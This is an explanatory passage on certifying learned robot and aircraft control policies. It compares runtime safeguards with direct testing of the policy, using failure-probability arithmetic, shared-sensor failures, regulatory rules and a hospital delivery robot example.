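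A safeguard can be simple enough to check with established methods. Engineers can trace a rule such as "Brake if anyone ahead is within 3.25 metres" to a requirement and inspect it line by line, and the rule stays the same when the supplier retrains the policy. A safeguard can also reduce the amount of testing. If the policy makes a dangerous move in a share $q$ of deliveries and the safeguard fails to correct a share $m$ of those moves, the collision probability is $qm$. If both shares are one in 100, that probability is one in 10,000. Supporting each share would take about 300 trials without a failure, compared with 30,000 for the robot as a whole.

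The saving depends on the safeguard and the policy failing for different reasons. Suppose half of the policy's dangerous moves happen because the laser scanner missed a person. A safeguard that uses the same scanner will miss all of these and 1% of the rest, so $m$ is about 0.5 and the robot hits someone about once in 200 deliveries. Testing the safeguard on 300 people whom the scanner can see would not reveal these shared failures.

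The case for certifying the policy is strongest for machines that have no simple safe response. An aircraft can't just stop as a delivery robot can, so its backup has to be able to fly. A safeguard against every hazard might have to perceive and predict as well as the policy does, and it would then be just as hard to certify. Safeguards also can't make a policy perform well. A shield might have prevented the goods vehicle's collisions, but it would not have helped the vehicle reach its goal in the third of missions where it was stranded, and it might have stranded the vehicle in others by blocking more moves. Even a developer who relies on a safeguard has to test the policy to find out how often the safeguard must act.

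Regulators may require both safeguards and evidence about the learned policy. The Delft guidelines require both at levels A and B. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not lower a learned component's assurance level just because it is part of a larger system. mefby describes a proposal for advanced automation under which an independent system could take over the job of a human supervisor.

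For a slow hospital robot, the safeguard is a better basis than the learned policy for claiming that the robot will avoid collisions, provided that the safeguard has its own sensor. The developer can then test the policy mainly for whether the robot reaches its destination and how often the policy triggers the safeguard. If an aircraft's backup controller can't handle every situation the learned policy might create, the regulator needs strong evidence about both the policy and the controller.
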